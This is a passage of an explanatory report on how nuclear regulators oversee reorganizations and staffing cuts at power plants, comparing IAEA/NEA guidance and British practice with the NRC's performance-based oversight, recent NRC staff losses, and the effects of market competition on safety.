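Most changes in a company have nothing to do with nuclear safety, and a full review of each would waste time. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore recommended quickly screening every change and keeping a written record of each decision not to look further. In 2014 the IAEA offered a checklist for this, in which managers ask whether the change affects particular posts, such as reactor operators, maintenance staff or the technical staff who support the reactor. They also ask whether it removes posts or people, or significantly adds to anyone's duties. The plan to outsource safety analysis would meet several of these criteria and go on to grading.

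The IAEA and the NEA both recommended grading a change as British Energy did, by the harm it could do if it went wrong. On that basis the outsourcing belongs near the top, because the contractor could make an error, the four remaining analysts could miss it, and the company could then modify a reactor based on a wrong calculation. A manager who graded it by its intended effect would put it near the bottom, since the plan is for other people to do the same analyses, with no effect on safety.

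British practice uses four grades, a Slovak operator whose scheme the IAEA reprinted uses five, and the IAEA recommended three. The definitions matter more than the number. The British code puts large-scale outsourcing of a significant safety function in its top category, which requires independent assessment, endorsement by a committee, the regulator's agreement and approval by a director. The IAEA's top category is for changes with a major impact that alter the declared basis of the licence. If a country's licence documents do not mention who does the safety analysis, managers there could argue that outsourcing it belongs in the middle category, and the regulator might never have to approve it.

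Changes meant to improve safety need a grade too. In 2001 the IAEA advised that a change intended to strengthen safety should get a higher grade if it has the potential to go wrong. For example, a company might create an independent safety audit team and staff it with its two best analysts. This would improve auditing but weaken analysis if nobody has replaced the analysts by the time they move. Similarly, engineers can damage a working system while installing a backup pump. A proposal with a good purpose may need grading more than others because colleagues are less inclined to question it.

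The person who wants a change should not make the final decision on its grade. The IAEA recommended that someone outside the responsible line of management review each grade and the reasons for it. According to the 2014 successor to that guidance, a risky change graded too low gets too little independent scrutiny, while grading trivial changes too high wastes staff effort and may lead staff to stop taking the process seriously.

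### Adding up small changes

The company could reach the same result without writing a top-grade proposal. If it released one analyst a month for a year, each release would look minor, and managers would fill in 12 forms without considering whether four people can check a contractor's work. In 2001 the IAEA told companies not to split a major change into several smaller ones, and to consider whether several low-grade changes add up to a large one. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommended that companies consider the combined effect of changes when deciding how deeply to analyse the next proposal.

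This can happen without anyone intending to avoid scrutiny. One manager does not replace an analyst who retires, another merges two teams, and the finance department freezes recruitment. Each decision may be reasonable given what the person making it knows.

A baseline helps only if it records past changes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommended that companies add each completed change to the baseline, which keeps it accurate but can hide the total reduction. By the twelfth month, the current baseline would show five analysts, and the last proposal would only have to justify going from five to four. The IAEA described the baseline as the initial state plus all the changes made since, which lets a reviewer compare the four analysts with the original 16 and ask whether anyone ever decided that the full reduction was safe.

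Changes in different departments can also combine. If the stations introduce new shift patterns in the year that the analysts leave, the operators have to learn a new routine while losing the people they used to consult. The IAEA warned that too many simultaneous changes could distract the operating staff, and that most of the changes would probably turn out badly because nobody had time to prepare them. It suggested reviewing, perhaps once a year, how all the recent changes interact. In a British Energy procedure printed in the same guide, the company put a review of its business support functions in its second-highest grade, partly because its many changes together could have a worse effect than any one of them.

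### Staying an intelligent customer

The company analyses each change in proportion to its grade. Most proposals will try to show that enough competent people remain, that responsibilities are clear and that training is arranged. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considered this too general to be much use by itself, and asked for an analysis of the particular risks of each change. For outsourcing, it recommended that companies list the safety functions they will outsource, work out how the change could damage each one, and state what they will do about it. The table applies the four dangers it named to the example, with safeguards that mostly follow the agency's suggestions and warning signs that fit this company.

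| Danger | In the engineering group | Safeguard | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can no longer judge the contractor's work | Four analysts approve results they do not fully understand | Show that the four cover every subject the contractor will work on | A second firm rechecks a sample and finds errors the four had missed |
| The company loses knowledge of its own plant | The reasons for old design decisions leave with 12 people | Record what they know, and train successors before they go | Stations ask questions that nobody in the company can answer |
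| Managing the contract overloads the staff | Four people must specify and check every analysis | Match the number of analyses ordered to the time available | Overtime rises and unchecked reports pile up |
| The company loses control of the contractor | The firm replaces experienced analysts with beginners | Set qualifications in the contract and supervise the work | The company sends more reports back for correction |

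The workload could become a problem. As a rough example, suppose the company needs 60 analyses a year and each takes ten working days to specify and check, for a total of 600 days. Four analysts working 200 days a year each have 800 days, which leaves 200 for emergency exercises, training and advice to the stations. If the number of analyses rises by a third, to 80, specifying and checking them would take all 800 days. British Energy's Scottish subsidiary had badly underestimated its unplanned work, so it is realistic to plan for a rise of this size.

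The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency was most concerned that a company would stop being an intelligent customer, one that understands both its own plant and the work it buys. British inspectors had feared the same at British Energy. Elsewhere the agency wrote that a regulator "may" or "could" do something, but here it wrote that the licensee "must" keep adequate control and the competence to assess the quality of the work. It also suggested that regulators ask for a rigorous demonstration of this capability.

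The guidance is less clear about how much the customer has to be able to do. The IAEA's 2014 report defined the capability as being able to assess technical work, but not necessarily to carry it out. The British inspectors' 1999 test was stricter and required the team to be able to do the work itself. The four analysts would satisfy either test on the day the contract started, because until then they did such analyses for a living. After ten years, some of the four will have retired, and their successors may have checked hundreds of analyses without doing one. The company might then still be an intelligent customer by the IAEA's definition, but it would no longer be one by the inspectors' test.

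The inspectors' test is the safer of the two for work this specialized, since a person who has never built a calculation may not notice what another person left out. It also takes more of the analysts' time. The company could let them do a few analyses a year themselves, but that would use some of the 200 days they have to spare. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency let each regulator decide how far ahead a company should plan to replace its experts. For the four analysts, a plan that covered only the length of the first contract would not cover the main risk.

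### Who checks the plan

A company that reviews its own reorganization needs a reviewer who is not motivated by the expected savings. The IAEA recommended independent groups of people with a mixture of skills, from inside or outside the company, and expected them to be less biased than the managers in charge of the change. It later listed the skills as nuclear safety, radiation protection, human resources, human factors and industrial relations, and operations. The reviewer recommends approving or restricting the change, but a named director or committee normally makes the decision.

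In 2001 the IAEA suggested that the people who best understand a change's effects might carry out the detailed evaluation of its risks. In the example, those people are the 16 analysts, who know which calculations are difficult and which contractors are good. But 12 of them are about to lose their jobs, so they have a stake in the result. The company could take their evidence and have an analyst from another utility judge it.

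The 2014 report is less helpful on this point than its predecessor because it combines two kinds of advice that can conflict. In its general management advice, the IAEA tells leaders to create a sense of urgency and make clear the change is not optional. It lists coercion, meaning direct threats, generally of some financial penalty, among the tactics managers can use against resistance. An analyst who keeps saying that the contractor is not ready can look like someone resisting change. Threatening that analyst would remove one of the few people able to spot the problem.

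The IAEA gave better advice a few chapters later in the same report. It told managers to treat people who resist with respect and to find the root cause of their objections. It also pointed out that some obstacles to change exist because somebody introduced them to protect safety, for reasons that may no longer be obvious. A company using the report would do well to apply this advice to all objections about safety, and to keep the tactics for persuading reluctant staff out of the safety review.

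### Releasing people in stages

Once the plan is approved, the company has to carry it out in the right order. In an engineering project, many tasks cannot start until an earlier one is finished. Nobody can test a valve before fitting it, for example. A reorganization has no such physical barrier. The company can release 12 analysts on 1 July even if the contractor is not ready, and accept a weaker organization. The IAEA wanted companies to avoid or even forbid this. It proposed a general rule that a company should take no irrevocable step until it has finished the enablers, or preparatory tasks, that the step depends on. Each enabler then works as a hold point, where the project stops until someone confirms that the task is complete. The IAEA added that regulators might use the same hold points for their own control.

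In the example, the company might divide the change into these stages:

1. The contractor's staff learn the plant by repeating analyses that the company has already done, and the company's analysts compare the results.
2. The two teams work side by side for six months on new analyses, while the only expert on pipe breaks trains a successor.
3. A director confirms in writing that the contractor's work is good enough and that the successor is ready. The company then releases six analysts.
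4. The company watches its indicators for another six months. If they stay healthy, it releases the other six.

The side-by-side period is an example of shadow working, in which the people giving up a task and the people taking it over do it together. The IAEA advised companies to decide beforehand how long the period should last, who should take part and what it should achieve. A signed sheet then records each responsibility that moves, who is handing it over and who is receiving it. Nobody should stop doing a job until the recipient has accepted it and is competent to do it. When shadow working is impossible, companies can use classroom training, practice in a similar organization or closer supervision in the early months.

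Shadow working means paying the 12 analysts for an extra six months, which costs $600,000, or half of the first year's saving in wages, on top of the contractor's fees. Managers with a budget to meet will be tempted to shorten it, so the decision to move on should depend on evidence that the contractor is ready, not on the date. Some enablers also depend on departments outside the engineering group. For instance, the computing department may have to give the contractor secure access to plant records. The IAEA considered tasks that cross departments the hardest to control.

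While the change is under way, the company needs targeted indicators that give early warning of its particular risks. In an extreme example from the IAEA, a company reorganizing a station's stores would learn little from counting emergency reactor shutdowns but a lot from counting missing spare parts. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suggested tracking working hours, the share of maintenance jobs done right first time, and how much reviewers comment on safety cases. The IAEA recommended tracking safety indicators from before the change until after it, because a company that starts counting overtime only after the analysts have left has nothing to compare it with.

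Indicators such as the number of comments on safety cases can be hard to interpret. If the four analysts send fewer comments to the contractor, its reports may have improved, or the analysts may be too busy to read them properly or may no longer see the mistakes. The table therefore includes a second firm to recheck a sample, which would show whether the reports had improved or the analysts were missing mistakes. The IAEA acknowledged in 2014 that indicators can mislead and told managers to support them with conversations, observation and, for larger changes, anonymous surveys.

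One drawback of staging departures is that analysts who know they must leave in a year will look for work now. The most employable will find it first, so the company may lose its best people well before it planned to release them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency treated resignations and strikes as unplanned changes, which the formal process does not cover. It expected companies to have arrangements for getting the safety work done anyway, and to return to the formal process if they later decided to make the loss permanent. In the example, the company would need to plan for the possibility that two of the four analysts who were supposed to stay also resign.

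Fallbacks are harder to find for people than for equipment, where engineers can often refit the old valve. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency mentioned bringing back retired staff, hiring short-term contractors and restoring the previous management structure as fallbacks. The IAEA conceded in 2014 that a return to the original structure may not be practical. Once six analysts have moved to jobs in other cities, the company's most dependable fallback is the six still on the payroll. The main safety benefit of working in stages is that the company keeps those six until the indicators have had time to change.

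### Reviewing the change afterwards

A reorganization has a less clear end than an equipment change, which finishes with tests and updated drawings. The IAEA observed that companies often skip the last step. Its 2014 report recommends a formal review perhaps six or twelve months after the change, or later, led by a senior person in a position to challenge the managers responsible. The reviewer asks whether the change achieved its purpose, whether managers finished every enabler and whether morale or safety has suffered. The company may then have to take further action or even reverse the change. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also advised interim reviews for large or complex changes.

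A review after a year would show whether the four analysts are working too much overtime, but not whether their successors will understand the plant. The IAEA accepted that harm can stay hidden for many years, until long after the people who knew about the change have left. As a partial remedy, it recommended in 2001 that companies keep monitoring after the project closes and review the baseline periodically, perhaps as part of the thorough safety reassessment that many plants undergo about every ten years.

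It also helps to keep a record of the reasoning behind a decision. If the file for the outsourcing records that four analysts were enough because the company needed 60 analyses a year, an engineer who opens it eight years later, when the company needs 90, can see that the justification no longer holds. Checking 90 analyses would take 900 days, and four analysts have 800 days a year between them.

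### What is left for the regulator

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency thought that a regulator who examined every proposed reorganization would waste much time and get in the way of management. It recommended that regulators publish how they will scrutinize reorganizations and the criteria they will apply, require the company to have a sound process of its own, and check a sample of how managers use it. Regulators could ask companies to get their agreement before making the most serious changes. In those cases, they should tell the company early what it must submit and answer promptly, because employees are waiting to learn whether they still have jobs.

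Throughout, the agency insisted that the regulator must not take over responsibility for the change, or appear to. It left open how strong the regulator's powers should be, writing that this depends on the country's law and style of licensing, the safety concerns weighed against the benefits, and whether the regulator has staff qualified to judge organizations. A country could therefore follow the paper whether or not it had a regulatory power like Britain's.

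For the engineering group, a regulator using this approach would read the baseline and the outsourcing analysis, ask the company to demonstrate that four people can be an intelligent customer, and later look at the figures for overtime and unchecked reports. The IAEA added that regulators should watch the long-term outcome in particular, in case a company gives up its technical base for a quick gain in efficiency. It also advised them to talk to electricity market regulators to avoid conflicting demands.

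This guidance does not settle what happens if the company completes every step and the inspectors still think four analysts are too few. Neither the 2001 guide nor the paper from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) sets a minimum number, and no general document sensibly could. A regulator with the power to halt the change can use it. Others can argue, wait for the indicators to worsen, or look for a rule the company has broken. The NEA wanted a good baseline and a good process to help regulators predict problems, because a deficiency may be hard to correct once the staff have left. To make such predictions, an inspectorate needs people who understand both safety analysis and organizations. Without them, it can confirm that the company filled in every form but cannot judge whether four analysts are enough.

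## The American case for judging performance instead of organization

American regulators doubted that an inspectorate could make that judgment reliably. The NRC required a minimum crew in the control room, but it did not decide whether a company had enough engineers in its offices. It inspected how the plant ran and intervened when the results were poor, an approach regulators call performance-based oversight.

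In the late 1990s NRC inspectors judged a plant's performance by how operators ran the reactor, the condition of the equipment, the quality of engineering work, and whether the company found and fixed its own problems. A company that had dismissed too many engineers could still get into trouble with the NRC, but only after the shortage had begun to show in its work.

### What companies still had to clear in advance

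American rules on the size of the control-room crew were stricter than Britain's Licence Condition 36, which sets no numbers. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(m), requires a site with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, each with a personal NRC licence.

The NRC also protected quality assurance staff, who audit departments, inspect repairs and examine the parts a plant buys. Companies must give them the authority to report problems and enough independence from budgets and schedules to insist on a solution. Each company describes its quality assurance programme in a document that the NRC has accepted, and needs the agency's approval before weakening the commitments in it.

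Some changes to emergency arrangements also needed approval. Companies that owned several plants wanted to replace the emergency centre near each site with one shared centre at headquarters. The NRC's commissioners themselves had to approve any such centre, and any centre more than 25 miles from its plant (NRC, 2001).

The NRC's broadest review came when a plant changed hands. The Atomic Energy Act forbids any direct or indirect transfer of a licence without the NRC's written consent. The buyer has to show that it has the technical skill and the money to run the plant, and the NRC examines how the new organization would control the plant. Some companies asked the agency to treat the creation of a holding company as approved unless it objected. The NRC replied in its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997) that the Act did not allow this. Between 1998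 and June 2001, the agency received transfer applications covering about 80 reactors, most of the country's total.

Deregulation also made the NRC look again at companies' finances. In 1984 it had stopped reviewing the finances of regulated utilities that applied for operating licences, because it assumed that state regulators would let them charge enough to run their plants safely. Companies that sold power at market prices had no such assurance, so the NRC again required them to show that their finances were adequate, and applied stricter rules on saving for the dismantling of their plants.

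A transfer review covers the organization that the buyer proposes at the time of the sale. The new owner can dismiss a quarter of the engineers two years later without another review. British inspectors faced the same gap after they licensed British Energy in 1996, and Licence Condition 36 closed it. The NRC relied on inspection to catch problems that arose after the sale.

### Organization charts leave the licence

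The NRC had once controlled organization more closely. Every reactor licence includes technical specifications, which are limits and rules that the company cannot change without a licence amendment. In the 1980s these typically contained organization charts of the plant and the head-office departments that supported it. A company that wanted to put its chemists under a different manager might have to apply for an amendment and wait for the NRC to approve it.

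In March 1988 the agency invited companies to take the charts out, in a letter known as Generic Letter 88-06, the NRC's *Removal of Organization Charts from Technical Specification Administrative Control Requirements* (1988). Its staff had watched companies alter their charts in many ways while staying safe, and had found that the charts did little by themselves to help. Companies had to put five requirements in their place:

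- The company must define and document its lines of authority, from top management down to the operating staff.
- One executive must be responsible for nuclear safety across the company.
- One manager at the site must be responsible for running the reactor and must control the work needed to run it safely.
- The company must identify the jobs that need an operator's licence.
- Staff in radiation protection, quality assurance and operator training must have enough freedom to resist pressure from operations.

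The reasoning was good, since a chart does not show which employees would be hard to replace. The Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina first proposed the change, and the owners of Westinghouse reactors supported it. Waterford 3 in Louisiana applied about two months after the letter, according to the NRC's *Issuance of Amendment No. 41 to Facility Operating License No. NPF-38*.

However, none of the five requirements concerns the number or skill of the engineers who support the plant. This mattered less in 1988, when most owners could recover the engineers' wages from their customers. Ten years later, when owners began to lose that protection, many no longer had to ask the NRC before reorganizing those engineers.

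### Why the NRC rejected the comparison with equipment

In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to loosen its rules on quality assurance. It complained that the agency required approval for changes that had little to do with safety, including some organizational changes, and estimated that this cost the industry more than $1 million a year. It wanted companies to use the test they already applied to equipment under 10 CFR 50.59. That test let a company alter its plant without asking the NRC unless the change made an accident more likely or more serious, made a new kind of accident possible, reduced a margin of safety or altered the technical specifications.

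The NRC refused to use the equipment test. Engineers can work out how a new pump affects the chance of having cooling water in an emergency, but the effect of a change in responsibilities or training on safety equipment "cannot be determined with any degree of certainty", according to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999). The agency had no technique for determining it, and its staff knew of no measured relationship between quality assurance and equipment reliability.

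This is a serious objection to reviewing a reorganization like a plant change, as the IAEA and the NEA went on to recommend. Nobody can calculate how much more likely an accident becomes when a company goes from 16 safety analysts to four. The NRC's argument rules out a numerical threshold for reorganizations, but it still allows a review based on judgment, which is the kind the IAEA and the NEA recommended. The NRC itself drew the cautious conclusion that companies should not be free to decide alone.

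The NRC then relaxed the rule in six limited ways. For example, companies could adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC had already approved, or use general job titles in place of specific ones. They could also reorganize quality assurance without prior approval, as long as the staff kept their authority and their independence from cost and schedule. The company judged whether it had met this condition and told the NRC afterwards. Six members of the public had written to oppose the institute's original request, and 11 letters from the industry had supported it. The NRC later explained that the rule took effect in April 1999 because nobody had filed a significant objection by the deadline. The institute then dropped the rest of its request, and the NRC stopped developing further changes to the quality assurance rules.

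### The commissioners decline to judge managers

The NRC came closest to assessing organizations directly in 1998. In 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that the NRC had no effective process for ensuring that companies kept competent managers at their plants. The GAO recommended that the NRC require inspectors to assess managers. NRC staff answered that inspectors already drew conclusions about managers from what they found in the plant.

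The staff then examined how useful those conclusions were. They studied inspection records from eight nuclear facilities and decided that they could infer something about management from the records, but probably could not detect decline early. Experts at a workshop in August 1997 had also broadly agreed that management and organization affect both people and equipment. In *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management*, the agency's executive director, Callan (1998), gave five options to the commissioners, the presidential appointees who set policy. The table shows how the staff rated each one.

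| Option | What inspectors would do | New regulations | Chance of success | Value as early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect the plant and draw no conclusions about management | No | High | Not applicable |
| 2 | Infer the quality of management from plant inspections, with better guidance | No | High | Low |
| 3 | Carry out targeted inspections for signs of good or bad management | No | High | Medium |
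| 4 | Assess how management performs, including safety culture and communication | Yes | Medium | High |
| 5 | Assess the knowledge and skills of the managers | Yes | Low | Unknown |

Option 4 seemed likely to give the most warning and was fairly cheap. By the staff's estimates, the new rule, guidance and inspector training would together have taken about 14 staff-years and $2 million. But the agency's lawyers saw significant legal issues, and inspectors would have had less time to check the plant itself. The staff would also have had to decide what counted as acceptable communication or organizational learning. If inspectors told a company that it fell short, the company could reasonably have asked for proof that the standard was related to safety.

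*Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that in June 1998 the commissioners kept only the existing practice, which let inspectors infer the quality of management from inspections. They told staff not to use management performance or competence in developing early-warning indicators, and ended funding for a more systematic method. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that the commissioners had initially disagreed. Shirley Jackson, the chairman, wanted better guidance for inspectors and a report on whether the agency could measure things like safety culture directly. Nils Diaz wanted inspectors to stop drawing conclusions about management altogether. The other two commissioners favoured the existing practice, and all four accepted the final text.

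The staff's ratings were estimates, and nobody had tried option 4. Even so, the commissioners chose a practice that their staff rated low for early warning.

### The argument from results

Suppose two nuclear companies each propose to cut their engineering departments by a fifth. One has just merged with a neighbour and is removing duplicate posts. The other is about to lose the only people who understand its emergency pumps. Their proposals may look alike, and the second company's may even be better written. An inspector who watches the pump tests, reads the repair records and asks why the same valve has failed three times has a better chance of telling them apart than one who reads only the proposals.

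Judging results also leaves companies free to improve. A company that owns several plants can share specialists among them and copy the best plant's methods at the others. In the 2001 notice, NRC staff cited American and foreign evidence for Jackson's view that the best-run plants are also the safest. A regulator that made companies justify every reorganization might delay changes that would make plants safer.

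The NRC based the Reactor Oversight Process, introduced in 2000, on this reasoning. The process replaced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, which issued ratings less often. Every three months companies report a set of measurements, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Inspectors check the figures and examine what the measurements do not cover. In the design the NRC (1999) described, crossing a threshold has the same safety significance and brings the same response whether the evidence comes from a measurement or an inspection.

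Each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. A plant whose results are all green receives only the standard inspections. As results worsen, the NRC adds inspections and meetings with management, and can ultimately order the plant to shut down. Companies therefore know beforehand what will bring more inspectors, and they can less easily dismiss a poor rating as one official's opinion.

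### The warnings of 1997 and 2001

The NRC twice considered whether competition called for anything more. In May 1997 its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked it, in *Proposed Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997), to consider cuts in staff and training that could affect safe operation. In the final statement that August, the NRC called such cuts a continuing concern but judged its existing rules generally sufficient. It committed to four actions. Three dealt with company finances, the identity of owners and relations with the officials who set electricity prices, and the fourth was a general promise to re-examine its regulations.

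In June 2001 the staff published a preliminary assessment of how mergers and sales affected the agency's work, and asked for comments. They wrote that excessive cost cutting for short-term gain "could result in longer-term adverse safety performance impacts". They recommended no special effort beyond continued monitoring.

NRC staff expected the effects of a bad reorganization to appear in stages. Inspectors would first see minor faults, such as operator errors or repairs that did not last. The company should then trace the causes and correct them. If it did not, more serious faults would follow, and the NRC would respond more strongly and ask why they were happening. The staff called the process "indicative" rather than "diagnostic" because it was designed to show that a plant had a problem and to look for deeper causes only as problems grew.

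The staff were less confident about companies that were running out of money. A desperate owner might postpone maintenance or end a training programme, and the effects might not appear for several months. They therefore recommended studying a special inspection plan for owners in financial difficulty, similar to the plans some regional offices prepared for strikes.

### Objections and the NRC's replies

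The expected sequence depends on the company noticing its own minor faults, and a cost-cutting programme may remove the people who notice them. The staff raised this problem themselves in 2001. Key employees might leave, or the company might decide to investigate only the more serious faults. Either change could reduce the number of reported problems while the real number rose.

The staff answered that companies that had taken over several plants had generally managed the changes well and improved their results. When two California utilities got into serious financial trouble, special NRC inspections of their plants found no harm to safety. But the wave of takeovers was only about three years old, and the staff described the agency's experience as limited. Their evidence showed that the feared decline had not yet happened, but not that the process would catch it if it did.

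Critics of the 1997 policy also wanted the NRC to review reactor owners' finances more often. New Jersey's official advocate for electricity customers suggested a review every two to five years. The agency replied that inspection was its main tool, and that it had found no consistent relationship between a company's financial health and its safety ratings. It had dealt with three reactor owners in bankruptcy. Two kept paying their share of their plants' costs and recovered, and the third was still bankrupt. But most of this evidence came from years when state regulators set prices that covered a utility's costs, so it could not show how an owner without that protection would behave.

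The campaign group NIRS argued that the NRC could not tell how much economic pressure contributed to shrinking safety margins, and cited the troubled Millstone plant in Connecticut. The NRC answered that many of these safety problems existed with or without competition, and that its ordinary programmes were the right way to deal with them. This is a good answer for a single fault, since inspectors can demand a repair without knowing why the company put it off. But they need to know the reason to predict the next fault, because a company that is short of money will probably put off other repairs too.

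Other critics asked for fixed limits that would make plants shut down for refuelling at least every 18 months and stay shut for at least 250 hours, so that companies could not rush maintenance. Illinois's nuclear safety department worried that performance-based rules might themselves erode safety margins. The industry complained that some of the NRC's concerns were overstated. The agency adopted neither the fixed limits nor the industry's view, and said it would treat refuelling and maintenance as safety questions in their own right.

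The invented company that wanted to keep four of its 16 safety analysts shows a gap in the American rules. Its control-room crew stays the same, its quality assurance staff keep their independence and nobody sells a plant. If the emergency plan relies on the analysts, the NRC might need to approve a change to the plan, but it would not need to approve the outsourcing itself. The plant's results could stay green for years. British inspectors could read the proposal before any analysts left, while an American inspector would probably not learn of the weakness until a calculation turned out to be wrong.

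### Organization returns as a cause of faults

After 2000 the NRC began to consider organization more explicitly, as an explanation for poor results. From the start, the Reactor Oversight Process covered three areas that affect everything a plant does: human performance, how the company finds and resolves problems, and whether staff are willing to raise safety concerns. In 2006, after the discovery of severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the agency tied these areas more closely to safety culture. When inspectors found a fault, they identified the organizational weakness that had contributed most to it, such as poor supervision or a lack of resources. If several faults at a plant had the same cause, the NRC raised it with the company. At plants with serious or repeated problems, it could ask for an independent assessment of safety culture and carry out its own.

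The 2006 scheme included the management of organizational change, but inspectors considered it only in the extra inspections of poorly performing plants. In 2014 the agency revised its list of causes, and "change management" became one that inspectors could attach to any finding. It applies when leaders do not use a systematic process to evaluate and carry out a change so that nuclear safety remains the priority.

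This resembles what Licence Condition 36 and the IAEA call for, but American inspectors work in the opposite order. They start with a fault and work back to the reorganization that helped to cause it, so they cannot record a careless reorganization as a cause until a fault has appeared. The seriousness of the finding depends on the fault, so a drastic reorganization that has so far caused one minor error produces a minor finding.

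The Palisades plant in Michigan shows what this kind of oversight can achieve. According to Power Magazine's *Safety Culture*, the NRC stepped up its inspections there in 2012, after an electrical failure shut down the reactor. In 2013 it found that staff saw the dismissal of some security supervisors as punishment for raising concerns. An outside investigator concluded that it was not, but managers apparently had not realized how far the problem had spread until the NRC pointed it out. They improved communication and training, and staff complaints to the NRC fell from 11 in 2013 to two in 2016. By the end of 2016 the plant was back in the best performance category. Inspectors found harm from a personnel decision and got the company to act, though they found it after the dismissals and at a plant they were already watching closely.

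Power Magazine also reports on a 2010 survey of safety culture that covered 97% of operating American plants. Plants with lower scores tended to have more unplanned shutdowns and were more likely to be under closer oversight the following year. This suggests that the kind of information the commissioners had kept out of their indicators in 1998 might have given some warning. But this is a correlation across many plants, so an inspector could not use it to tell whether a particular reorganization would do harm.

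### Fewer people at the NRC

A regulator that waits for results before acting needs enough experienced inspectors to recognize them. Since 2025 the NRC has lost many staff while rewriting its rules and reorganizing. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The order also set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on extending the lives of existing ones, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, and in July Commissioner Annie Caputo announced her resignation. Kaufman's *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack* (2025) reported that critics feared for the agency's independence.

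The first results mostly concern new reactors. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a framework for licensing reactors of any type. In October it allowed applicants to reuse data from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. The agency called this the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. The order covers all the regulations, so the rewrite could also change the rules on crews, quality assurance and licence transfers.

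The NRC's workforce fell 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to a GAO report cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the agency. Nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned, and the NRC dismissed only four people. A federal hiring freeze kept it from replacing many of those who left. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes him as saying the departures included "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting another 196 posts.

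Crowell has the same worry that British inspectors had about British Energy. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replies that the agency is changing how it makes decisions, not just asking fewer people to do the old work faster. Officials told the GAO that new methods could reduce the number of staff needed by about 300, and the agency approved construction of one small reactor in 14 months, four months early. Most of the people the GAO consulted were not concerned about the NRC's ability to ensure safety, though the GAO thought it was too soon to assess the effect of the new methods. Faster licensing does not show whether inspectors would notice a weakened engineering department at an old plant.

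In March 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reported an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%. The resident inspectors, typically two at each plant, would stay. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants themselves had missed. Performance-based oversight relies on such findings for much of its warning, so cutting inspection hours would weaken the American system more than it would weaken a system in which companies must also submit their reorganizations in advance.

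The NRC announced its own reorganization in February 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) describes a plan with separate groups for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, each combining licensing with inspection. The agency promised a new organization chart and a change management plan within 60 days, and hoped to finish the reorganization by the end of September. Its announcement gave no details of staffing levels, which would have shown whether the inspection teams would keep enough experienced people while their duties and managers changed.

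In November 2026 the NRC published a rule narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had asked the agency in 1997 to examine staff cuts at nuclear plants. Under the rule, the committee will no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years, and it will not be able to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The commissioners can still ask for its advice. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

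## Did competition make nuclear plants less safe?

In 2001, NRC staff could say only that the harm they feared from competition had not yet appeared at American plants. Economists have since compared reactors that moved into competitive markets with reactors whose owners still charged regulated prices, over most of another decade. These comparisons are the best evidence on the question, but they mostly measure problems that shut reactors down.

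### How profit can help or harm safety

Many people in the industry, and some economists, expected competition to reward owners who ran their reactors well. Once built, a nuclear plant is cheap to run. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, a doctoral thesis, cites federal figures of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for steam plants that burn fossil fuel. The costlier plants usually set the market price, so a nuclear owner makes money in almost every hour the reactor runs. A failed pump that forces a shutdown is therefore both a safety problem and a financial loss. A regulated utility could pass much of the cost of replacement power on to its customers, but an owner selling at market prices bears the loss and has more reason to fix the pump beforehand. In 2001, an NRC regional administrator told The New York Times that stressing safety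 and managing a plant well helped the bottom line.

People who feared competition pointed to safety work that has little effect on output. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told the same newspaper in 2000 that the buyer of a plant clearly had a commitment to nuclear power, but that one could also argue the buyer was "only trying to make a quick buck". Such an owner could profit for years from equipment and expertise that earlier owners had paid for, without renewing either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also warned, in its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation*, that competition could leave some utilities unable to finance safe operation in the long term.

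American law also limits a plant owner's liability for an accident. Under the rules in force in 2010, as Hausman describes them, each company bought $375 million of private liability insurance. After an accident, the owners of all the reactors would contribute up to about $112 million per reactor. With 104 reactors, the insurance and contributions came to roughly $12 billion, and the federal government would pay any claims above that. An owner would still lose its plant, which gave it a strong reason to avoid accidents, but it would not bear the full cost of the worst ones.

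Hausman argued that the effect of competition on safety depends on the kind of work involved. If the same maintenance prevents both shutdowns and accidents, an owner exposed to market prices should do more of it, and safety should improve. If safety depends on separate work, such as looking after spent fuel or guarding the site, the owner gains little by doing more than the NRC enforces. Plants need both kinds of work, so she concluded that theory could not predict the overall effect.

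### Output rose after the sales

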